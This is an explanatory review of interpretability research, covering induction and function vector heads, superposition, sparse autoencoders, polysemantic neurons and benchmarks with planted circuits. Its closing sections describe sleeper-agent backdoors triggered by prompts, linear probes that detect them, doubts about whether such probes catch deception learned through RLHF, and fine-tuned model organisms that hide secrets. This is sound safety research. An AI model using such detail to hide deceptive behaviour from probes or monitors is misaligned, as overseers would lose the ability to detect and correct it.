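In an initial test, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, as earlier studies had found. Removing function vector heads reduced it even more, especially in larger models. But heads' induction and function vector scores were correlated. The top heads on one score typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other, although seven of the 12 models had no head in the top 2% on both, and the overlap in the other five was only 5–15%.

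Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test, removing heads of one kind while keeping the top 2% of heads of the other kind. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still reduced it substantially. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally, so someone who studied only that model could have reached the wrong conclusion about larger ones.

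In models larger than 345 million parameters, however, removing induction heads affected the loss-based score more than removing function vector heads did, though the difference shrank as models got larger. This explains much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues, whose evidence was about loss.

The comparison somewhat favours function vector heads, because researchers select them for their effect on few-shot tasks, but select induction heads for how they attend to random tokens. Using separate tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage, though it doesn't remove it. But the selection method doesn't explain why removing induction heads had so little effect in the larger models. In ordinary models of this size, token-copying heads don't seem to be the main cause of few-shot learning.

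Function vector heads may not share one mechanism either. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) tested three Pythia models on two kinds of rule and found two groups of these heads whose removal shifted the models' answers in opposite directions. Averaging over all function vector heads can hide this difference.

### What happens during training

Models might still need induction heads to learn the function vector heads that replace them. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy started to rise at about the same time. Function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, and both their scores and few-shot accuracy kept rising. Many of these heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction.

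Yin and Steinhardt suggested that induction heads may be a stepping stone to function vector heads. Alternatively, the heads that change from one type to the other might combine induction with another mechanism, and their induction scores might fall because they no longer perform only induction. Yin and Steinhardt found this second explanation less convincing because function vector heads with low induction scores also mattered for few-shot accuracy. But the first explanation does not account for the function vector heads that never had high induction scores.

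Watching heads develop can't show whether one stage is necessary for the next, so Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by changing the training. They trained one model with a billion parameters as usual and another without counting errors on any token an induction head could have predicted. For example, if "Harry Potter" had already appeared in a text, the second model's training didn't count errors in predicting "Potter" after a later "Harry". The rule excluded 31.7% of the training tokens.

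By the end of training, the second model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at repeating random tokens. Only one of its 128 heads ever had a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen tokens barely affected copying in the first 5,000 steps, so the drop in copying depended on which tokens were ignored.

The researchers then tested both models on 34 few-shot tasks that require a new answer, such as naming Egypt's capital. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. They therefore also used prompts in which it never did:

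| Prompts | Ordinary training | Reduced copying |
|---|---|---|
| Standard examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Right answer never among the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The model with reduced copying did about as well as the ordinary model on standard prompts and better when copying couldn't help. On three sentence-level tasks, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 4.7% when the right answer was missing from the examples, so most of its apparent skill there probably came from copying. Function vector heads still formed in the model with reduced copying and still mattered for these tasks.

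The loss-based score, by contrast, got worse as this model trained, even though its few-shot ability developed. When Şahin and colleagues scored only tokens that copying could not predict, the model did no worse than the ordinary one. The sudden early rise that Olsson and colleagues saw therefore seems mainly to reflect learning to copy. The rise did happen when they reported it, but a model can develop the same ability to learn tasks from examples without it.

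This is better evidence than timing alone, but it does not show that few-shot learning can happen without induction, because the altered training weakened copying without eliminating it. Accuracy was low on many tasks, and although a 2.8-billion-parameter model gave similar results, harder tasks or larger models might not. Şahin and colleagues acknowledge these limits of scale and difficulty.

### Different training, and a broader meaning of "induction"

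The relative importance of induction heads and function vector heads also depends on how a model is built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary models with grown and looped ones. Grown models start with few layers and duplicate some of them during training, while looped models run the same layers more than once for each token. Removing induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in grown and looped models than in ordinary ones, although function vector heads remained important.

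In the grown model, most of the strong induction heads descended from heads that already behaved like induction heads early in training and were then copied when layers were duplicated. So models of the same size can rely on induction heads to different degrees, depending on how they were trained.

One could still defend the original hypothesis by broadening the definition of induction heads to include more abstract heads, such as the "symbolic induction heads" that Yang and colleagues describe in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). These heads continue patterns of abstract variables, such as ABA, in which the third item repeats the first. Their outputs resemble function vectors.

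*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested whether a function vector supplies what symbolic induction heads normally produce in Gemma 2 2B. Without examples, adding the vector raised the model's accuracy from 1% to 86% on ABA patterns and from 11% to 89% on ABB patterns. If the vector fully replaced the heads' output, disabling the heads should not change these results. With the heads disabled, accuracy stayed at 89% on ABB but fell to 65% on ABA, so the vector replaced their output only partly.

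Olsson and colleagues allowed for abstract matching, so this defence partly fits their account. But they also required an induction head to copy repeated random tokens. A head that continues abstract patterns without passing that test may do something similar to the toy circuit, but the evidence from two-layer models doesn't show how that head works.

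## Do large models store concepts as the toy model of superposition predicts?

Language models seem to recognise far more concepts than they have neurons in any one layer. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that partly overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a network small enough to understand almost completely. Many researchers came to believe that large models also use superposition, and much of the field turned to methods for undoing it. In October 2026, one of the people who had helped establish that view argued that they had all misread the evidence.

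### Five features in two dimensions

The toy network receives a list of feature values, x, compresses it into a shorter list, h, and tries to rebuild the original:

> h = Wx
>
> x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that stands for one feature in the compressed list. Wᵀ is the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature along the direction it used to write it. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and b holds a constant, or bias, for each feature. Training minimises the error

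> L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance that the researchers assigned to feature i. They also generated the features themselves. Each was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1.

When the network had only two dimensions for five features that were always active, it represented the two most important features in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning usually zero, it represented more of them. Five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, were represented as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

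The overlap between two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. Neighbours in the pentagon are 72° apart, so they overlap by cos 72° = 0.31. The other pairs are 144° apart and overlap by −0.81. If feature 1 alone is active, with a value of 1, the five readings before ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU removes the negative readings, but the two neighbours still look slightly active. A bias of −0.31 removes those readings too. It also lowers feature 1 to 0.69, which the network can correct by lengthening the directions:

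| Active features | Length of directions | Bias | Readings for features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1.20 | −0.45 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.20 | −0.45 | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

The last row shows the drawback. When features 1 and 3 are active together, the network detects neither and outputs feature 2, which is absent. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023) gives the example of a network that might mistake "dog" and "heart" together for "apple". Such errors are rare if features are sparse. If each feature is active 5% of the time, about 20% of inputs contain exactly one feature and only about 2% contain two or more.

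The values in the third row work well for a feature at full strength, but with them the network would reconstruct a feature at 0.5 as 0.28. The trained networks therefore learned only a slight negative bias. Without ReLU, superposition never helps, because a purely linear network cannot remove the overlap.

Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with 400 features and 30 dimensions, and measured what share of a dimension each feature got:

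> Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and one in a pentagon scores 2/5. Across a wide range of sparsity, the network tended to put features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, so each got half a dimension. The researchers thought there was a good chance that this geometry was at least partly specific to the toy model.

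### What the toy model takes for granted

Elhage and colleagues claimed that superposition occurs in at least some networks trained in a fairly natural way, and that it may therefore occur in practice. They also hypothesised that real networks noisily simulate much larger, sparser ones. But they wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

That caution was justified, because the researchers built several things into the toy model that are open questions for a language model. They generated the features themselves, so they could check directly whether a direction in the network stood for one, whereas nobody has a list of the features of English. They also made the features sparse, which is plausible for language, since most concepts are absent from most sentences. The toy network only had to reproduce its input, while a language model has to compute something from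 it. A further experiment did show that a toy network can compute absolute values on features in superposition.

The most doubtful assumption is that features occur independently. In the toy data, knowing that one feature is active doesn't help predict the others, whereas text that mentions a car is more likely than usual to mention a road. Elhage and colleagues considered correlated features essential for understanding real networks and began to study them, but they were far from a general theory.

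The toy model's features are independent, which also limits what the network can do when it has more features than dimensions. It can't merge "red car" and "blue car" into a general "car" feature, because no two of its features have more in common than any other two. It can only drop features or represent unrelated ones in overlapping directions.

### A neuron with two meanings

*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the observation that many neurons are polysemantic from the hypothesis that the network stores features in superposition. Researchers often treat polysemantic neurons as the visible sign of superposition, but superposition is only one possible cause of polysemanticity.

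Neurons can look polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, A as (1, 1) and B as (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but there is no superposition because the two directions are perpendicular and there are as many dimensions as features. Adding the activations recovers A, and subtracting the second from the first recovers B.

Superposition can also occur where single neurons aren't a natural unit. In the pentagon, rotating all five directions together by any angle wouldn't change the network's output, so there is no reason for any feature to line up with either of the two compressed numbers. The residual stream of a transformer is similar in this respect.

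Alternatively, the neuron may track a single concept that the observer doesn't recognise. A commenter on the same post imagined a neuron that becomes more active when a physical system gets warmer and when two separate pockets of gas mix. Both changes increase entropy, but an observer who didn't know that concept would think the neuron was polysemantic.

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from Google. It responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an introductory article by AISafety.info, said that "as far as anyone can tell" cats and cars share no underlying feature that would explain this. If the neuron detected "sleekness", for instance, it should also respond to snakes and ferrets. The article reported that researchers had run such experiments on neurons like this one and found that they responded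 only to cats and cars.

Language models gave similar results. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites a study of Pythia models in which Gurnee and colleagues found many polysemantic neurons and showed that small combinations of them could recover a concept cleanly. Superposition would explain that result, but so would perpendicular features like the two in the example above.

### The rise and disappointment of sparse autoencoders

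If unrelated features share neurons, researchers have to separate the features before they can study them. A sparse autoencoder attempts this by running the toy model roughly in reverse, expanding the activations, a, into a much longer list, f, and rebuilding them from it. A standard training objective is to minimise

> error in rebuilding a + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

where λ sets how strongly training favours having few active entries. Given the two compressed numbers from the pentagon, an autoencoder with five entries might recover the five original features.

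In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. A human rater gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The autoencoder's entries looked much more interpretable, and one seemed to represent God. In 2024 Anthropic researchers applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model, and again found many entries that people could label.

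By 2025 the results looked less impressive. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams got different dictionaries from the same model, and that entries were vaguer than their labels. The entry labeled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no evident connection to religion. On practical tasks such as lie detection, the dictionaries generally did no better than simpler methods.

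Staff of Goodfire, which sells interpretability and so has a commercial interest in the method, have described the same problem. In the podcast *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, they discussed why classifiers trained on raw activations sometimes beat those built on autoencoder features at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal information. Still, Goodfire lists an October 2025 project with the Japanese company Rakuten that put autoencoder-based probes into production to detect personal information.

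Neither the successes nor the failures are strong evidence about superposition itself. An autoencoder learns to describe activations as sparse combinations because its training rewards that, whether or not the network uses those combinations. Autoencoders can even produce well-labelled dictionary entries for untrained networks.

Autoencoders can also split one quantity into several features. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle, which takes two dimensions. An autoencoder with five evenly spaced directions can rebuild any point on that circle exactly, using at most two neighbouring entries. Someone who labelled the entries "morning", "noon" and so on would seem to have found five features in two dimensions. A second autoencoder could do equally well with all five directions turned by 20°. This is one way two teams could get different dictionaries from the same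 model.

Autoencoders' failures don't refute superposition either. A classifier trained on labelled examples learns exactly the distinction researchers will test it on, while an autoencoder has to find that distinction without labels. Superposition also predicts good results for classifiers. In the pentagon, a simple classifier could detect feature 1 very well even though all five features are in superposition. An autoencoder may also fail because its dictionary is too small or because the network stores some things in other forms. Claflin argues for the second explanation in *Feature Integration Spaces*, claiming that autoencoders consistently leave polysemantic entries, however accurately they rebuild the activations, because they assume that features simply add together.

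### The cat-and-car neuron reread

Nick Cammarata worked with Chris Olah on the original InceptionV1 research and in 2023 started a project at OpenAI to explain neurons automatically. He now works at Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026. Goodfire has an obvious interest in the conclusion that neural networks are easy to interpret, but it had also invested in sparse autoencoders, which would be less necessary if that were true.

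Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), which he calls a working hypothesis, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He looked again at the images that activate the cat-and-car neuron and proposed that they share a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that the neuron also fires for fox faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Round shapes inhibit it.

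*What are polysemantic neurons* described this test, but the result here is the opposite. If the new examples are right, the claim that the neuron responds only to cats and cars was false. But the V shape may not be the whole explanation. A pure V-shape detector should respond about as strongly to a plain V on a white background as to a cat's face with the same outline. If the neuron responds much more strongly to the cat's face, it also carries information about cats. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share.

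In 2020 Olah, Cammarata and colleagues published a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They interpreted this as the network storing the feature in a combination of neurons so that later neurons could read it back out. In the essay, Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. This is a stronger objection to superposition than a new label for one neuron, because superposition is useful to a network only if something can recover the feature.

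He also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural changes meant to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. He judges that 99–100% of them are in the new version, which has the same size and training data. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories, such as one car neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things.

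In the toy model, unrelated features overlap because there are too few dimensions. Cammarata's small networks instead merged related features, which the toy network could not have done because none of its features were related. If his judgements of the neurons are sound, this is a clear case of a toy result failing to transfer because the toy data assumed unrelated features. It doesn't show that related concepts never overlap in the way the toy model describes, or that a language model behaves like an image classifier.

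### Neurons that branch

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron starts to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think them unrelated.

On this account, things share a neuron for a reason that researchers can discover, whereas on the superposition account they share it merely because they rarely occur together. Cammarata lists other ordinary causes of apparent polysemanticity, including poor tools, poor explanations and a network that learned badly. He at first struggled to explain one neuron in a large language model, which responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated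 the Bengali, he found that both contained "pr" words.

The example is persuasive, but it also shows that a determined researcher will often find a common thread. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' study of BERT, both raters saw a pattern in most of the random directions they examined, so a plausible label needs a test that it could fail.

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. A neuron's activation in such a model can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign, or "pole", separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

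Counting poles makes the result look cleaner than counting neurons would. If a neuron's two poles were independent, only about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs could be unrelated. In the toy model, two unrelated features at opposite ends of one line are a form of superposition, and the network used this arrangement most often. Such a neuron would count as two clean poles in the audit.

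### How loose is "one main job"?

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). He thinks Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

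Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation has to be before he ignores it. For example, one neuron's strong activations are about the *Titanic*, while its weak ones extend to other voyages and to steam engines. In the small samples he examined more closely, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures when he counted only strong activations. He included an overall figure mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

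The rise from about 1.7% in 2023 to 90% is less informative than it looks, because the two figures come from different models and use different measures. Cammarata's OpenAI project counted a neuron in GPT-2 XL as interpretable if a short explanation written by GPT-4 captured more than half the variation in the neuron's activity. Only 5,203 of 307,200 neurons met that standard. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who otherwise thinks the essay is an important advance, warns that the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

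Cammarata has also returned to GPT-2 XL and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, with a sampling error of about 4 points either way. This estimate and the 2023 test cover the same model but use different measures. A neuron could have one obvious meaning and still fail the 2023 test because GPT-4 described it badly, or because the description didn't predict its weak activations. Scoring the same 500 neurons by both standards would show how much of the increase comes from better explanations.

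*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, applies stricter tests to descriptions. It also comes from Goodfire, and Cammarata is a co-author. The paper studies a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, which supports Cammarata's decision to concentrate on strong activations.

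They then gave another language model descriptions of neurons. Using only a neuron's description, the model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It also simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token, and putting these simulated values back into the network repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

These results are much harder to dismiss than a judgement that a neuron appears to have a single use. The 95% result is the weaker of the two, because random text is an easy comparison. Tigges and colleagues give the example of a neuron for Colorado that has a second use connected with tornadoes. A description that mentioned only Colorado would lose little accuracy, because the second use is rare. They conclude that most neurons have one use, or one that matters far more than the rest, and that some are genuinely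 polysemantic.

### Clean parts and a complete picture

Nanda also objects that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. In his deliberately odd example, a neuron for pointed objects becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Correctly labeling each neuron separately would not reveal the plan.

Combinations may matter more in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous study of 23 open models, measured how many neurons a model needs on each token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Between the smallest and the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the Qwen3, OLMo and Granite families. Even if each neuron had one clear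 meaning, explaining a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model by listing its active neurons would require a very long list.

The same study found that part of the apparent tidiness in two mixture-of-experts models came from how they sort tokens, because a neuron that receives only certain kinds of token will respond to few kinds. The study has not yet tested this on Goodfire's model, where the sorting depends less on the token itself. Goodfire's model kept about 8% of its active neurons under Tigges and colleagues' rule, and about 18% when the study also counted a component they had left untouched. The pseudonymous researchers also plan to test the 90% figure by labelling neurons themselves.

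### Judging a neuron by what it adds

Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, avoid some of the argument over labels by examining what a neuron does to the output. Whenever an MLP neuron is active, it adds the same list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it raises the score of "John", although the unrelated topics make it look polysemantic.

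In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This counts against the simplest version of superposition in neurons, in which one neuron shares its capacity between concepts such as cats and cars. The neuron's fixed output would then contain something of each, so it would add both every time it fired.

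However, their method relies on the J-lens, so it could miss an unrelated contribution that doesn't correspond to a single token. It is also debatable whether "John" is one concept here or two men's names with the same spelling.

Neurons can be judged by the same practical test as autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text, but about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour.

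### Telling the two accounts apart

Even if every neuron had only one meaning, superposition could still occur in the residual stream. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons in each of its 48 layers, and each layer's neurons write into a residual stream only 1,600 numbers wide. Their output directions can't all be perpendicular, so some must overlap. If most of these neurons stand for different concepts, the stream carries more features than it has dimensions, which is superposition by Elhage and colleagues' definition. Finding that each neuron has one meaning would therefore be evidence against superposition within the neuron layers but, if anything, evidence for it in the residual stream.

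The two accounts give different reasons why things share a neuron. Under superposition, the pairs that share should tend to be ones that rarely occur together, since those seldom interfere. Recursive generalisation predicts that related pairs will tend to share, and related things such as "diy" and "do it yourself" tend to occur in the same texts. Researchers could take a random sample of neurons with two apparent meanings and check whether the two occur together more or less often than chance. They could also train the same network several times from different random starting points. If the sharing is arbitrary, the pairs should mostly change between runs. Similar pairs should keep returning if the sharing follows from relatedness. The people judging relatedness should not know which pairs are real and which the researchers have shuffled.

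The toy model also predicts particular mistakes. In the pentagon, activating features 1 and 3 together makes the network output feature 2. To test this in a language model, researchers could look for concepts whose directions overlap in the residual stream, put two of them in the same prompt, and check whether later layers respond as if a third were present. They would need to identify the concepts without a sparse autoencoder, because it can produce overlapping directions of its own.

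## Do results on networks with planted mechanisms hold for ordinary ones?

As the XOR networks showed, many incompatible explanations may pass the same tests. Some researchers therefore score interpretability methods on how well they recover a mechanism or fault planted in a network. These scores are informative about ordinary models only if the test networks resemble those models in the ways that affect the method's performance.

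### Compiling a program into weights

The most direct way to know a network's mechanism is to write the mechanism yourself. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to a transformer's parts. An operation applied to each token separately becomes an MLP, and one that selects positions and averages their values becomes an attention head.

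One of their programs computes the share of tokens so far that are "x":

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | x | b | x |
| Is it "x"? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of "x" so far | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An MLP computes the third row, and an attention head in the next layer averages it over the positions so far. Tracr gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. Of the 14 dimensions for this program, 12 hold the input and the other two hold the variables in the last two rows.

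A compiled network looks very different from a trained one. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues point out in *InterpBench* (2024) that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero, and that none of its features are in superposition.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They froze the compiled weights and trained only the compression to match the original network's output and its state after each layer. The program for counting "x" still worked with six dimensions instead of 14.

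A compressed network for sorting numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its internal states no longer matched those of the original compiled network. The compiled network had a separate dimension for each place in the sorted list, while the compressed one seemed to store the place as a single number. Even this limited training therefore changed part of the mechanism, so the program no longer described it exactly. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for an interpretability method.

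### A method that failed on the easy networks

The idea of a minimum bar assumes that compiled networks are easier to explain than trained ones. Results from ACDC, the automated search later used in the word-frequency study, cast doubt on this. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* and tested it on two Tracr networks. They scored it by AUROC, where 1 means that it ranked every connection in the true circuit above all the others.

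When ACDC replaced activations with values from other inputs, it scored 0.679 on the program for counting "x" and 0.200 on one that reverses a list. When it replaced them with zeros, it recovered both circuits perfectly, possibly because some connections carry the same value for every input, such as a token's position. Swapping inputs leaves that value unchanged, so ACDC can't detect the connection, but replacing it with zero can break the program.

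The same method, using values from other inputs, scored between 0.853 and 0.982 on three circuits that people had found by hand in trained language models. Anyone who first required the method to pass on the compiled networks would have rejected a version that appeared to work better on trained ones.

The higher scores are less certain than they look, because the hand-found circuits may be wrong. The researchers who found these circuits also used patching, so ACDC may match the circuits partly because its method is similar. Gupta and colleagues checked the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small and found that some components outside it affected the output more than some inside it.

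### Training a network to follow a chosen circuit

InterpBench is an attempt to build more natural networks whose mechanisms are still known. It contains 86 small transformers. Of these, 85 implement programs compiled with Tracr, and one implements a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

Gupta and colleagues choose which component should hold each variable, then train the network to behave accordingly. Suppose they wanted a particular attention head to hold the carry in a sum. Training would reward the network for giving these answers to 32 + 54:

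| What the researchers change | Required answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 86 |
| The carry head's activation, replaced with its value from 47 + 28 | 96 |
| The activation of a head outside the circuit, replaced with its value from 47 + 28 | 86 |

Gupta and colleagues added the requirement in the last row to an earlier training method. In their experiments, networks trained without it often passed the other two tests even though components outside the chosen circuit helped compute the output. When the requirement was included, swapping the activations of components outside the circuit one at a time almost never changed the output.

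Removing all the components outside the circuit together gave worse results. When Gupta and colleagues replaced these components' activations with their averages, accuracy on 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. The lowest score came from a network that only had to copy its input. A circuit that is correct by construction can therefore get a mediocre faithfulness score.

The circuits may also not be entirely correct. In one network, half of the components outside the circuit changed the output at least 75% of the time when set to zero. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this may be evidence of errors in the circuits, although it also fits the common view that zero is an unreliable replacement value.

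Networks trained on one swap at a time can also still develop backups like those in GPT-2 small. For 69 later networks, the researchers swapped a random half of the outside components at once to discourage such backups.

### Is the forced network natural?

A network trained to implement a chosen algorithm may differ from one that learned its own solution. Researchers can only plant algorithms they have thought of, and ordinary training often finds others. For example, someone planting an algorithm for modular addition before 2023 would probably not have chosen the one some trained networks learn, which represents numbers as rotations at several frequencies. If researchers instead train the network without constraints, they have no known algorithm to check their interpretation against.

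By some measures, InterpBench networks are fairly similar to ordinarily trained ones. Their weights are distributed much more like those of ordinary networks than Tracr's are. Gupta and colleagues also ran ACDC on networks of each kind, removed the parts it rejected at various thresholds, and measured how accurate the networks remained. Across five tasks, the results for InterpBench networks had an average correlation of 0.80 with those for ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for Tracr networks. The correlation was 0.86 for networks trained without the extra requirement, so the requirement may make networks less like ordinary ones, but the researchers consider the difference too small to support a substantial claim.

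One unnatural property of the InterpBench networks did affect the results. Their gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly, were very small, possibly because the researchers had trained the networks until they passed every test. ACDC, a discovery method that does not use gradients, clearly beat two that do. In an earlier comparison, mostly on circuits found by hand, ACDC and one of those methods had performed about equally well.

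Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their small, single-purpose networks won't give faithful results on large language models. That follows if the method fails because it can't handle even a simple circuit, but not if it fails because these networks have unusually small gradients, which an ordinary model may not have.

### MIB and the missing answer key

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, mainly use ordinary models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so the benchmark scores a proposed circuit by its faithfulness:

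> faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything removed) / (full model's score − score with everything removed)

Here "score" means a logit difference. A method proposes circuits of many sizes, and MIB measures the average gap between their faithfulness and 1. Mueller and colleagues also trained one network with a known indirect-object circuit, following InterpBench, and scored methods on that network by AUROC. The results for the indirect-object task allow a rough comparison:

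| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose connections at random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patch each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Estimate the effect of patching from gradients at several steps between two inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Keep connections where one part's output resembles the next part's input | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

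The method in the last row matched the gradient method above it on the known circuit but did little better than chance on Qwen. Patching connections separately had the best score in the table on GPT-2 small but did worse than random on the known circuit. It is slow to run, so it was used with fewer examples, which may have worsened its results.

The known-circuit network may be a poor guide to ordinary models, or faithfulness may give high scores to circuits the models don't use. We can't tell which from the table, because the type of network and the measure change together. Scoring the known-circuit network by faithfulness as well would help separate the two explanations.

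A low score in an ordinary model is also ambiguous. MIB includes interchange interventions for the carry in two-digit addition. One method, distributed alignment search, trains directions in the activations so that swaps along them have the predicted effect. Swaps at the best layer matched the carrying algorithm 65% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 35% of the time in Gemma 2 2B. The same method reached 99% in Llama for the variable that holds the answer to a multiple-choice science question, so it can work well in that model.

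The method may have missed the carry, or the models may not use one. The parallel paths that Lindsey and colleagues proposed for Claude 3.5 Haiku give the right sum without a carry. If researchers had planted a carry in the network, they would know the method had missed it.

### Probes for planted backdoors

Model organisms can be full-sized language models, but their makers know only the fault they trained in. The makers can test whether a method detects that fault, but they have no known circuit to compare with a proposed one.

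In 2024 Anthropic researchers tested probes on the company's sleeper agents, models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. They built the probes from generic pairs of text in which a person asks the model whether it is doing something dangerous and it answers "yes" or "no". The pairs contained no information about the trigger or the planted behaviour, but the probes still predicted which prompts would set off the bad behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. They worked for several base models, triggers and training methods, and for two kinds of bad behaviour, writing vulnerable code and insulting the user.

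The researchers attribute the probes' success to these models representing whether they are about to misbehave along a very prominent direction. They leave open whether a model that became deceptive without being trained to would do the same. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* also suggests that the probes may work because the model organism is too simple. Training a model to switch between two modes encourages a clear internal representation of the switch, but deception that develops in other ways might not involve such a switch.

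According to a forum post, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* challenges the Anthropic result by finding that simple probes don't generalise to unintended deception. RLHF is training that uses people's judgements of a model's answers. If the finding holds up, the score of 0.99 applies to planted backdoors but not to deception in general.

### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

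Fine-tuning can also make a planted behaviour easy to find for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 model organisms with the chat models they came from. The models had 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and others gave risky financial advice or hid a secret word in a guessing game.

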